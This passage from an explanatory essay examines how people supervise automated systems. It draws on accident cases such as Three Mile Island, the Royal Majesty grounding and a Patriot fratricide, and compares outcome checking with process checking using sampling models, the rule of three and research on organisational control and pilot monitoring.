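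Almost from the start, there were two signs that the valve was open: the pressure kept falling, and the pipe downstream of the valve was hot. Under one of the plant's procedures, a temperature of 200 degrees Fahrenheit in that pipe indicated an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285. But one of the valves had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings there. They attributed the heat to the leak, which had been a sound explanation until the accident.

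### Royal Majesty

The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had far more time. The ship ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island in June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), it was about 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

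The cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose within about an hour of departure. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position using only its last known position, heading and speed, and so ignores sideways drift from wind or current. The autopilot used these estimates as if they were satellite positions and steered to keep the estimated positions on the planned line.

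The officers regularly plotted the ship's position on the chart, but they took it from the same GPS receiver, so each plot agreed with the route. The bridge system had an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the system's own dead-reckoned position drifted apart. This check also failed, because the receiver was using dead reckoning too and the two positions stayed in agreement. The error grew by only about half a mile an hour, too slowly for any single plot to look odd.

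The first sign was a small "DR", for dead reckoning, on the receiver's display, more than 30 hours before the grounding. The crew could also have checked the ship's position independently with Loran-C, a second radio navigation system that used stations on land, and, in the last few hours, with buoys. On the final evening the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the approach to Boston and wrongly accepted it as that buoy. The officer who relieved him did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had.

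The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line begins its statement of probable cause with the watch officers' overreliance on the automated features of the bridge system. That description is fair, but it could suggest that the officers had stopped checking. They were still making routine checks, none of which could detect this fault.

### China Airlines 006

Norman's example of hidden compensation by an autopilot came from a China Airlines flight on 19 February 1985. The Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right-hand engine lost thrust. The stronger thrust on the left began to swing and roll the aircraft to the right. A pilot flying by hand would have countered this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not use the rudder in cruise, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further left.

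Unlike the officers on the Royal Majesty, this crew knew something had failed. The flight engineer was trying to restore the engine, and the captain was watching the falling airspeed. Meanwhile, the wings stayed almost level, so the outcome the autopilot was controlling looked normal. The first sign that the autopilot was running out of correction was the control wheel, which was in front of both pilots and turned well away from its usual position.

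When the autopilot could not turn the wheel any further, the aircraft began to bank. The captain, still concerned about speed, disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose himself, which removed the remaining correction. The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet. The crew regained control at about 9,500 feet, a few minutes after the engine lost thrust. Two people suffered serious injuries.

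The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly, with overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The crew focused so closely on the engine and the speed that they missed the autopilot's command and, once the aircraft started to bank, the instrument that showed the bank.

### Patriot in Iraq

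In the cases so far, somebody could in principle have reversed the outcome as it developed over seconds or hours, but a missile launch leaves no such interval. Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and can fire on them automatically or after its operators approve. Hawley and colleagues describe crews in both Gulf wars who monitored the system while it engaged ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode. It succeeded against those missiles, but Hawley and colleagues judge the number of engagements of friendly aircraft unacceptable. They attribute these engagements to track misclassification, particularly in the 2003 war.

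One of those aircraft was a British Tornado returning from a mission on 23 March 2003. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, apparently heading for the battery. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an incoming missile and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen in the Tornado. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

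The process failed because an input was missing. To question the classification, the crew would have needed evidence that did not come from the same radar track, such as a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. But the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and the crew had only a limited link to other units. The track itself might have held clues, since aircraft and missiles fly differently, but recognising them in a minute takes training, which a later Army analysis discussed. Once the crew had fired, checking the outcome could only show them what they had done.

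### The five accidents compared

| Accident | What failed | Where the first sign was | What the supervisors were watching | Time from first sign to visible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Radio altimeter (input), which put the autothrottle in a landing mode (process) | False gear warning and −8 feet on the captain's display, then the word RETARD | The descent to the glide path, then the landing checklist | About 10 minutes from the first gear warning, just over 70 seconds from RETARD |
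| Three Mile Island | Relief valve did not obey the signal to close (actuation) | Falling pressure and a hot discharge pipe | A light that showed the signal, and a misleading water level | About two hours until the core was uncovered |
| Royal Majesty | GPS antenna connection (input) | "DR" on the receiver's display | Positions plotted from the same receiver | More than 30 hours |
| China Airlines 006 | Engine thrust, which the autopilot offset until it reached its limit | Engine instruments, then the turned control wheel (command) | The engine and the falling airspeed | A few minutes |
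| Patriot, the Tornado | Classification of a friendly aircraft (process) | Outside the battery's own display, in a wider air picture | A symbol for an incoming missile | About a minute to decide, and no way back |

The last column measures different things in different rows. Anyone present could have recognised the grounding and the falling airspeed, but the operators at Three Mile Island could not see from the control room that the core was uncovered, because they had no direct measurement of the water level in the reactor itself.

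### Would parallel checking have prevented them?

In every row, there was evidence of the fault before the outcome went wrong, usually in the inputs, commands or actuation. This does not show that supervisors who monitored these would have prevented all five accidents, and Dekker warns against this kind of reasoning from hindsight. An investigator who knows how a flight ended can trace the events backwards and pick out the reading that mattered, but the crew saw it among dozens of others, without knowing that an accident was coming.

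Dekker distinguishes data that were available, meaning physically present somewhere in the situation, from data that were observable, meaning people could notice them given the design of the displays and everything else they had to do. The word RETARD was available, since it was on both pilots' displays for more than a minute and a half, but it is much less clear that it was observable as a warning.

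The 737 displays the word RETARD both in the landing mode that caused the accident and in a normal descent mode in which the autothrottle also reduces thrust to idle. The crew had used the normal mode about five minutes earlier, after the first officer asked whether he could begin a descent at idle thrust. When RETARD appeared again, the aircraft was again descending and slowing down as they wanted. To see the problem, a pilot had to remember that the mode the crew had just selected for this descent should have displayed a different label. Dekker doubts that someone on his seventeenth flight in the type would have recalled that.

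The later cues were harder to notice in another way, because they were changes that didn't happen. After the first 70 seconds by Dekker's count, or 75 by the Dutch Safety Board's, the aircraft should have stopped slowing down and the autothrottle should have changed mode. Neither did. People are poor at noticing that something has stayed the same when everything up to that moment has matched their expectations.

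All this explains why the crew missed the mode better than it explains why they missed the falling airspeed. Speed is an outcome, and pilots don't need to understand altimeters or autothrottle modes to see that 125 knots is less than 144. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the crew had failed to monitor speed and pitch, but it could not establish why they missed the loss of speed in the last 25 seconds or so. The checklist and the display may both have contributed. The display shows speed as numbers on a moving strip, whereas on older round dials pilots could recognise a wrong speed from the angle of the needle without reading a figure.

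Checking outcomes could also have revealed the problem earlier. Turkish Airlines required its crews to abandon a landing in poor visibility unless the approach was stable by 1,000 feet. When the captain called out that height, about 43 seconds before the stall warning, the flaps were not in their final position, the thrust was below the minimum, the speed was too high and the crew had not completed the checklist. A go-around would have taken the aircraft back up without anyone having to diagnose the autothrottle fault. But this cue, too, is clearer in hindsight. Flight Safety Foundation research cited by the Dutch investigators found that many landings follow approaches that miss such criteria, particularly those for thrust and checklists.

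Other crews met the same fault and landed safely, so their flights provide a better test than the accident alone. The Dutch Safety Board lists six such flights, two of them by the same aircraft in the two days before the crash. At Damascus, the day before the crash, the autothrottle stayed in the landing mode for 94 seconds and the speed fell 16 knots below its target. The thrust levers then went forward at 1,400 feet, and the crew disconnected the autothrottle a little later. It looks as if the crew recovered by checking the outcome, and the aircraft was high enough for a late correction to work. At Calgary, five months after the accident, the first officer had his hand on the thrust levers, felt them move back at about 150 feet and pushed them forward again.

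The four flights after the accident were on the glide path, on stable approaches, when the thrust levers moved to idle. Their crews had no reason to expect idle thrust, so the change stood out. They intervened within ten seconds, and the speed never fell more than 4 knots below its target. On two of these flights, and on one at Heathrow two days before the accident, both autopilots were engaged. They disconnected because the altimeters disagreed, which also alerted the crews. The crew of flight 1951 had tried to engage a second autopilot about three minutes before the crash. It did not engage, partly because the left-hand system had stored the −8 feet reading, and they continued with one.

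These six flights suggest that the same fault was much easier to catch when it produced a visible change, but they are not a fair sample. Boeing had sent 737 operators a notice about the accident in March 2009, so the later crews may have been watching for the problem. Nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. Another airline had received four pilot reports of altimeter trouble on one aircraft, and a search of flight data found 17 comparable incidents that no crew had reported.

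The other accidents don't clearly favor parallel checking either. The operators at Three Mile Island were checking one step in the process when they looked at the indicator light, but it showed the command sent to the valve, and they needed to know whether the valve had closed. An officer on the Royal Majesty who compared the autopilot's position with the GPS position would have found that they agreed perfectly, although both were wrong. On China Airlines 006, the crew concentrated on a failed engine and stopped watching the aircraft's attitude. Patriot is the strongest case for parallel checking, because no other kind could have helped, but the crew had only a minute and little evidence from outside the system.

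Parallel checking could have worked in these accidents if the supervisors had checked the failed link against an independent source, understood the result and had time to act on it. Telling supervisors to monitor more closely doesn't give them any of these things. Boeing nevertheless relied on monitoring. In 2004 its safety board reviewed two flights on which the autothrottle had gone into landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and concluded that pilots had enough warning to step in. After the accident, Boeing advised crews to monitor their main flight instruments and the mode display carefully.

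Dekker objects that this tells pilots to watch the automation more closely, even though one faulty sensor can still mislead it. Billman, Corry and colleagues, discussing the same flight in *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*, acknowledge the failed altimeter, the unexpected mode and the confusing alerts, but hold that the crew's anticipation and monitoring were inadequate and that pilots can learn to do better. Dekker partly agrees, since he accepts that asking "if only they had" can prepare people for future flights and denies only that it explains a past one.

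The Dutch Safety Board asked for changes to equipment as well as training. It wanted Boeing to make the radio altimeters more reliable, and the US and European regulators to ensure that the autothrottle responded better to false height readings. Newer software already compared the two altimeters, but it was not suitable for every 737 of this generation and had not fully fixed the problem. The Board also asked Boeing and both regulators to assess an audible low-speed warning. A crew reading a checklist would hear it, even if they did not know which altimeter the autothrottle used.

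## When is checking the outcome enough?

The crew at Damascus apparently needed only to notice the speed, because they still had the height to correct it. Outcome checking is enough when five conditions hold together:

- An independent source can measure the outcome.
- The supervisor knows the acceptable limits.
- The harm is reversible, or comes slowly enough to stop.
- The supervisor has the means and the authority to act.
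- A good result is unlikely to be luck.

A cold store for frozen food can meet all five. Suppose an automatic system runs the compressors to keep the air at −24°C, and the food must stay below −18°C. The night attendant carries a thermometer that isn't connected to the control system. If the cooling fails, the store warms by about a degree an hour, and the attendant can start a standby unit without asking anyone. In July, the store would not stay at −24°C unless the cooling was working.

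"Enough" here means enough to prevent the harm. The thermometer won't show that a compressor is wearing out if it still keeps the freezer cold, just as the water level didn't show that the tank's valve was worn. The food stays frozen, though the owner may pay more for a late repair.

In three of the accidents already described, at least one condition was missing. The officers of the Royal Majesty did not use an independent source, the operators at Three Mile Island could not measure the water level in the reactor, and the Patriot crew could not undo the launch.

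Even when the outcome is visible, there can be no limit to check it against. An airline dispatcher reading a computer-generated flight plan can compare the reserve fuel with the legal minimum, but has no similar figure for judging whether the route is good.

The person monitoring also needs the means to intervene. The first officer of flight 1951 could restore thrust only by holding the levers forward or disconnecting the autothrottle. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, argue that a supervisory system can never be completely closed, because the person must be able to set subgoals for it. The person also needs the authority to act. An attendant who has to phone the owner at three in the morning before starting the standby unit has the means but not the authority, and the food keeps warming during the call.

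Luck is the hardest of the five to judge. In the two days before it crashed, the Amsterdam aircraft landed safely twice despite the altimeter fault, and anyone checking only the outcome would have counted both landings as successes.

### The timing condition

Whether harm is slow enough to stop depends on the supervisor as well as the process:

checking interval + time to recognise + time to decide and act < time margin

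The whole interval between checks counts because, in the worst case, the first sign of a fault appears just after the supervisor looks away. If the supervisor checks only outcomes, the time margin starts when the fault first shows in the outcome, however long the fault has existed.

In the cold store, the attendant would treat any reading above −23°C as abnormal. At a degree an hour, the air takes another five hours, or 300 minutes, to reach −18°C. Suppose the attendant reads the thermometer hourly, needs 10 minutes to rule out a door left open, and takes two hours to decide on the standby unit and get it running. The total is 60 + 10 + 120 = 190 minutes, so hourly checks are frequent enough. If the attendant missed one round, the total would rise to 250 minutes, which is still under 300. Missing two in a row would bring it to 310, and the food could spoil.

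Suppose the pressure in a chemical plant's mixing vessel can start to climb and burst a safety disc ten seconds later. The operator glances at the gauge every five seconds, needs three seconds to be sure that the rise is real and four more to choose and close the right valve. The response can therefore take up to 12 seconds, which is too long. To act in time, the operator would have to look more often than every three seconds for the whole shift. An alarm cuts the delay before the operator notices the rise almost to zero, but recognising the problem and acting still take seven seconds. That leaves three seconds to spare, and only if the operator is at the controls and knows at once what the alarm means. An automatic trip that vents the vessel would be better.

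The sum should use the times expected on a bad day. On flight 1951, a pilot who glanced at the speed every five seconds would have had ample time within the 30-second margin, so that approach satisfies the condition on paper, but nobody was looking that often during the checklist.

If the supervisor can't shorten any of the three terms, the remaining option is to lengthen the margin by watching an earlier link in the chain, such as the mode display on flight 1951.

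### How often to look at a changing signal

In a 1966 report for NASA, *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues treated a person watching instruments as someone taking samples. They started from a rule in communications engineering that reconstructing a varying signal requires at least two samples in each cycle of its fastest component. If a pointer's fastest cycle takes ten seconds, the observer has to look at least every five seconds. If the temperature in a store takes at least four hours to complete a cycle, a reading every two hours is enough.

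Each look also takes time, and an observer who has to read a value precisely needs longer. In the model, the share of an observer's time that one instrument takes is

T = 2w × (K log₂(A/E) + C)

Here w is the signal's highest frequency, so 2w is the number of looks per second. A is the typical size of the signal's variation, and E is the reading error the observer can tolerate. K is the time needed to take in one bit of information, and C is the time needed to move the eyes and make the shortest possible glance. Halving E adds K seconds to every look.

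A pointer that takes ten seconds to swing back and forth needs a look every five seconds. If each look takes half a second, the instrument occupies 10% of the observer's time, and ten like it occupy all of it. Problems start well before there are ten instruments. Senders and colleagues assume that a person attends to one thing at a time, so when several instruments need attention at once, some have to wait, and the observer can miss an event on one of them.

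Most supervisors need only check whether a signal is within its limits, which Senders and colleagues call check-reading. They don't need to reconstruct the signal. The observer should look again when the chance that the value has left its limits passes a threshold, which depends on how much effort a look takes and how much harm an unnoticed excursion could do. A supervisor can safely wait after a reading in the middle of a wide range, but should look again soon if the reading is close to a limit. Outcome checking takes little attention largely because a supervisor with wide limits can look away for much longer than one who is following the value itself.

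The report's experiments strongly supported the simple theory of how often and how long people look, according to its abstract, but the more elaborate models were still untested. An earlier experiment also agreed well with the two-samples rule, although its observers were only check-reading four signals. Senders and colleagues explain that because the four signals had equal strength and equal limits, the observers' looks had to be in proportion to the signals' frequencies. With unequal limits, that proportion would not have held.

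In 1970 Sheridan published a procedure for deciding how long a supervisor should wait between samples to get the best overall payoff. It assumes that the supervisor resets the controls after each sample using the best information available. Taking a sample subtracts from the payoff, but while the supervisor waits, the controls stay set for conditions that may have changed.

People don't find the best interval between checks by instinct. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to sample it. The experiment penalized them for each sample and for the size of their errors, and their choices departed from the best strategy in consistent ways. This is a reason to calculate the interval from the process instead of leaving it to habit.

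One serious limit of these models for finding faults is that they take a signal's speed from its known behaviour, and a fault can change that speed. The temperature in a cold store may drift slowly for years, then rise several degrees in minutes when a door jams open in a heatwave. The sampling rule gives a checking interval for ordinary variation, and the timing condition gives one for the fastest fault worth guarding against, so a supervisor needs the shorter of the two.

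### What a clean record proves

Supervisors often justify light checking by a good record, such as 300 automated jobs completed without a failure. A system that fails one job in a hundred would still produce that record about one time in twenty. In general, a system with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n jobs in a row without a failure. That chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

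| Clean results in a row | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that an operation is safe because no patient has yet come to harm. By the same rule, a record without failures proves little about rare failures unless it is very long. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, a system has to complete 300,000 jobs without failing, which would take 41 years at 20 jobs a day.

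The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and alike. Three hundred readings on one voyage are not 300 independent trials, since one loose cable can affect them all. Three hundred landings in clear weather are little evidence of how a system will perform in fog, and the count may have to start again after a software update. The count also includes only failures that somebody could see, so every position plotted on the Royal Majesty after the antenna cable came loose would have counted as correct.

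The bound can also mislead in the other direction if people treat it as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using a deliberately cautious figure to make a decision may lead to a worse one. Suppose the old system fails in 2% of jobs, over many thousands of them, and its replacement has completed 100 jobs without a failure. The upper bound for the replacement is 3%, so a manager who compares 3% with 2% keeps the old one. Yet the replacement is probably better. Two standard Bayesian calculations that start with no prior knowledge give it average failure rates of about 1% and 0.5%.

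Those two estimates differ by a factor of two, which illustrates why Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from existing knowledge, such as the record of similar equipment. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding bounds together makes the exaggeration worse. If five parts of a system have each passed 300 tests, adding their bounds gives an upper bound of 5% on the system's failure rate, while 300 clean runs of the whole system would give 1%.

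How strong a system's record must be depends on the other conditions. A 1% chance of a cooling failure each night is tolerable in a store where the attendant can catch it and start the standby unit, but the same chance of failure would be far too high for a system that launches missiles.

### Judging work by its output or by watching it

Managers faced the choice between these two kinds of checking long before control-room operators did. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes a company's parts division where 22 people in purchasing bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped the items employed about 1,400 people.

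The purchasing staff asked three or four manufacturers for a price, then chose one based on price and what they knew of each one's reliability. Because they could compare prices and sample the goods that arrived, they did not have to find out how a supplier made a part. Warehouse foremen watched people pick and pack, asked why they were doing a job in a particular way, and checked each worker's output at the end of the day. Performance was harder to measure in the warehouse because many tasks were partly unique and some needed teamwork.

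Ouchi attributes the difference in staffing to how each department controlled its work. The headcounts exaggerate the effect of control, because moving boxes takes more people than ordering them. Managers also made up at least as large a share of purchasing (3 out of 22) as of the warehouse (about 150 out of 1,400). It is more informative to compare the number of people checking with the number they checked. The warehouse needed 150 managers for some 1,250 workers, while 22 people in purchasing could deal with 3,000 firms.

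From such cases Ouchi derives two questions. Can the organisation measure the output? And does it understand how the work produces the result?

| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Output easy to measure** | Apollo moon programme: either kind of control | Fashion boutique: control by output |
| **Output hard to measure** | Tin-can plant: control by behaviour | Research laboratory: neither works well |

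Nobody can write rules that make someone a good fashion buyer, but the shop can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins, stock turnover and markdowns on leftover dresses. A manager at the can plant who sees every step done correctly knows the cans are good without looking at them. The plant is an odd example for the bottom row, though, since anyone can inspect a can. No set of steps guarantees a laboratory discovery, and it may take decades before anyone knows what a discovery is worth, so the company relies on choosing scientists who already have the right training and values.

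Checking the outcome is enough when the outcome can be measured and failures can be tolerated. Apollo met only the first condition. It was easy to tell whether the capsule had returned, but even one failure would have done too much harm, so hundreds of ground controllers watched every step.

Watching behaviour and measuring output also do different jobs. *Organizational Control* (Ouchi and Maguire, 1975) studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that neither was a substitute for the other. In the warehouse, the foremen used both.

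### Leaving the method free

Outcome checking has a further advantage when nobody fully understands what makes the work succeed, as in the boutique's cell of Ouchi's table. A supervisor who checks every step against their own expectations tends to reject methods they would not have used, including better ones. For example, a flight-planning program might send an aircraft on a long detour to catch a strong tailwind. A dispatcher who compared the route with the usual one would think it was an error, but independently checking the flight time, fuel and terrain clearance would show that it saves time and fuel.

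Checking the outcome also takes less attention. If the cold-store attendant looks after 12 stores and each reading takes ten seconds, the hourly round takes two minutes, not counting the walk. Checking the pressures, valves, defrost timer and control sensor might take four minutes per store, or 48 minutes of every hour, which would leave little time for a store that had a problem.

Psychologists have tested the argument about freedom by telling people that they will have to answer either for their results (outcome accountability) or for how they reached their decisions (process accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of process accountability. But it points out that telling people how they will be judged also sends a signal about their relationship with the person judging them, and that the experiments take little account of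 this.

The benefit of process accountability seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability consistently improved judgments in simple tasks, where each cue counts separately. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on the others.

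The longest test supports checking outcomes. It was a ten-month forecasting tournament (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*) with questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Participants in the three main groups received the same training in good forecasting practice before they were randomly assigned. One group was accountable only for accuracy. The second was accountable for its process, measured by how actively its members researched and updated their forecasts and how useful other forecasters found their explanations. The third was accountable for both equally.

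The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The process group did significantly worse than either other group, though the differences were small.

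This result may partly show that people improve at whatever earns them points, since the groups were compared only on accuracy and the process group earned no points for accuracy. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that critics could call their process scheme unfairly weak because its guidelines were too vague or its feedback too slow.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments including the tournament and the work of de Langhe and colleagues, found no overall difference between outcome and process accountability. When it separated the tasks by complexity, outcome accountability did better in complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better in simple ones, by almost a full standard deviation. These figures deserve caution because the results varied enormously between experiments,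 even within each group of tasks. The paper's participant counts are also inconsistent. Those in its table add up to 1,362, but the total in the text is 1,080, and the same pair of group sizes appears beside two different studies.

The pattern still fits Ouchi's table reasonably well. Holding people to set steps helps when they know which steps lead to a good result, but can keep them from finding something better when they don't. The experiments don't show which kind of checking catches more faults, because they measured the performance of the people being judged. A compressor works the same whether or not its supervisor looks at the valves, but training an AI model on outcomes does change how it works.

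The supervisor in Ouchi's purchasing department rarely interfered with how agents chose a supplier, but strictly reminded them never to accept gifts from one. A bribed agent might still bring back an acceptable price and a sound part, so checking either would not reveal the bribe. Dispatchers who accept unfamiliar routes from a planning program can likewise judge most of each plan by its results and separately check for the few things that must never happen on the way, such as entering closed airspace.

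## What does parallel checking demand of a person, and can people do it?

If a supervisor can't safely wait for the outcome, someone has to check the steps that lead to it. This takes four different checks, and people can carry out each one without actually testing anything.

### The four checks

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 31,000 feet and air traffic control clears it to descend to 16,000. A diagram in AeroSafety World (2008) traces the path of such an instruction through the aircraft. The crew's selections on a control panel go to the mode logic, which determines which control laws apply. The control laws produce pitch and roll guidance, and the autopilot turns this into commands for the actuators, which move the control surfaces. Measurements of the aircraft's new state then feed back into the system.

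| Check | Question | Expectation needed beforehand | Independent source | How the check becomes empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Is the automation working towards the right goal, from true data? | The clearance, and roughly what each sensor should read | The controller who gave the clearance; an altimeter with its own sensor | Comparing an entry with itself, or two displays that share a source |
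| Process | Is it following the rule that this situation calls for? | Which mode should be active now, and which should come next | The aircraft's behaviour, compared with what the mode should produce | Reading the label without working out what it implies |
| Command | Is the command sensible in direction and size? | A rough figure, such as low thrust for a descent | A rule of thumb, or the usual command in the same conditions | Having no figure in mind, so that any value looks normal |
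| Actuation | Has the equipment done what the command required? | What should move, how far and how soon | A sensor on the equipment itself, or a direct effect of its movement | Reading the signal sent, or looking before anything has had time to move |

The Flight Safety Foundation lists three questions that a pilot should be able to answer at any time: what did I tell the aircraft to do, is it doing that, and what did I plan for it to do next? These questions help with the input check, but a pilot who misheard the clearance could still answer all three correctly. That is why pilots repeat clearances over the radio for the controller to check.

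The process check is harder because most of the evidence comes from the automation's own display. On a Boeing 747-400, for example, the autopilot can cruise in either of two vertical navigation modes. In the mode labelled VNAV PTH, it follows the planned path and begins the descent by itself at the right point. In VNAV ALT, it holds its altitude and flies past that point. Until then the aircraft stays level in both modes, so a pilot can't use the altimeter to tell which one is active. The pilot has to read the label and know what it implies for the descent.

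To check a command, an operator needs to know roughly how large it should be. An operator who doesn't know that the water tank's valve usually stands near 60% can't tell that a reading of 80% is unusual.

An actuation check can fail even when the evidence is in plain view. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, a NASA report by Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), describes how the crew of Spanair flight 5022 went through the appropriate checklist before take-off but did not notice that the flaps were in the wrong position. The aircraft crashed shortly after leaving the runway. The report links such misses to inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on a task, or expecting a certain value, fail to see a different value in front of them. Making people record a reading does not solve this because, as Bainbridge points out, operators can write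 numbers in a log without noticing what they are.

### Monitoring as sensemaking

Every check in the table requires the supervisor to have an expectation before looking. *A Model of Monitoring as Sensemaking* (Billman, Mumaw and Feary, 2020) also treats expectations as central to expert monitoring. It distinguishes a pilot's mental models, which are general knowledge such as how an autopilot mode works, from the situation model, which is the pilot's picture of this aircraft now and in the near future. The pilot builds the situation model from mental models, past experience and current observations, then uses it to decide what to look at next.

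Mumaw and colleagues worked through several difficult situations with experienced airline pilots. In one, an aircraft bound for San Francisco is at 31,000 feet and must cross a waypoint at or below 16,000, but air traffic control tells the crew to delay their descent. The monitoring cycle might then run as follows:

1. **Pose a question.** Can we still get down in time?
2. **Gather evidence.** The crew look at the distance to the waypoint and the wind, and listen to the radio for signs of how long the delay will last.
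3. **Compare it with an expectation.** By a common rule of thumb, an airliner needs three nautical miles to lose 1,000 feet, so losing 15,000 feet takes 45 miles.
4. **Update the picture.** If the aircraft is 60 miles from the waypoint and covering 450 nautical miles an hour, it will reach the 45-mile point in two minutes.
5. **Decide what follows.** The crew slow down to keep their options open and plan what to tell the controller if they reach that point without permission to descend.

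Once the crew start down, they expect the mode label to change to one for a descent at a set speed, the aircraft's height above the planned path to shrink quickly, and the label to change again when the aircraft nears the path. If that height shrinks too slowly, they can extend the speed brakes or fly faster to steepen the descent.

The comparison takes some judgement, because speed and height always vary a little. A pilot who sees the speed drop by three knots has to decide whether this is ordinary variation or a sign that their picture of the situation is wrong. Mumaw and colleagues give the example of a pilot who realises that the speed keeps falling because the autothrottle is no longer controlling it. The crew of flight 1951 needed to realise the same thing.

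Billman, Mumaw and Feary reject the view that monitoring is a scan pattern, a habitual route the eyes follow around the instruments. Their NASA report reviews decades of eye-tracking research on pilots. Researchers have found recognisable patterns among the few main flight instruments, especially when pilots fly an approach by hand, but nobody has found a meaningful pattern across the whole flight deck. One reason is that many studies tracked pilots' gaze only on the main display.

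Even with the main instruments, looking at one for longer can accompany either good or bad performance. In one simulator study, 20 Airbus pilots flew an approach by hand, and the four who flew it best spent more time than the others looking at the attitude display, which shows the aircraft's pitch and bank. In another, ten Boeing 737 pilots flew an approach on autopilot that they should have abandoned. The five who continued spent more time looking at the attitude display than the five who abandoned the approach. The tasks differed, so these results don't contradict each other, and they fit the idea that the right place to look depends on the situation.

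Mumaw and colleagues object similarly to mathematical models like that of Senders and colleagues, in which people look most often at whatever changes fastest. These models predict eye movements fairly well, but an indicator's rate of change does not capture its value, which depends on what the pilot is trying to find out. A mode label, for example, may stay the same for twenty minutes and then matter more than any pointer on the panel.

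The sensemaking model has its own weakness as evidence because it draws partly on interviews with pilots, and experts don't always know how they do what they do. It is more convincing about what a competent check involves than about how often pilots make one. Researchers have since built training on the model, as in *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, a study of 19 first officers.

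### Redoing the work, testing it, or waiting for a change

A supervisor can check a process at different depths. Suppose six late trains are approaching a junction, and a computer decides the order in which they go through.

The most thorough method is to redo the computer's work. Six trains can go through in 720 different orders. If a signaller needed two seconds to judge the delay that each order would cause, comparing them all would take 24 minutes, and the trains would reach the junction long before then. Redoing the work is reasonable when the task is short and a mistake is serious, as when two nurses separately calculate a drug dose. For continuous work, it can add more work than the computer saves. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer's.

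In a plausibility test, a person checks only whether the answer could be right. The signaller might check that every train is going to a platform long enough for it, that none will wait more than ten minutes, and that no express will follow a slow train. This might take half a minute. Plausibility tests find bad answers much more reliably than second-best ones. This one will catch a train on its way to the wrong platform, but it will pass an order of trains that causes three minutes more delay than the best one.

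The signaller could also check only at transitions, such as when a new train approaches the junction or the computer changes its plan. Between transitions, the computer follows a plan the signaller has already checked. In its guide to monitoring, the Flight Safety Foundation similarly asks airlines to teach pilots that the risk of leaving the flight path rises in predictable situations, and that they should manage their other tasks so they can monitor properly at those times.

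In Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker's simulator study of short airline flights, the automation changed mode about 43 times per flight. If reading a new mode and working out what it implies takes five seconds, 43 checks take about three and a half minutes. Crews have time for that over a whole flight, but the changes tend to bunch together in the climb and descent, when crews are busiest.

Checking at transitions misses anything that drifts between them, such as the slow build-up of scale in the tank's valve. It also misses transitions that people don't know about. The officers of the Royal Majesty did not know that their GPS receiver had changed to dead reckoning.

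A supervisor can combine these depths. The signaller could run a plausibility test at each transition and redo the decision only if the result looks odd.

### Can anyone check a machine that decides better?

Bainbridge argued that operators cannot check the process behind some automated decisions. Companies install a computer because it does the job better than the operator. If engineers can fully specify a decision, the computer can make it faster than a person, consider more factors and apply the criteria more precisely. To confirm in real time that the computer is following its rules, the operator would have to make the same decision just as well and as fast.

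The operator can therefore judge only whether the computer's decisions are "acceptable" at some higher level. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the job, the operator's idea of what is acceptable is suspect too. When the operator and the computer disagree, it isn't clear whose decision should stand, and Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible.

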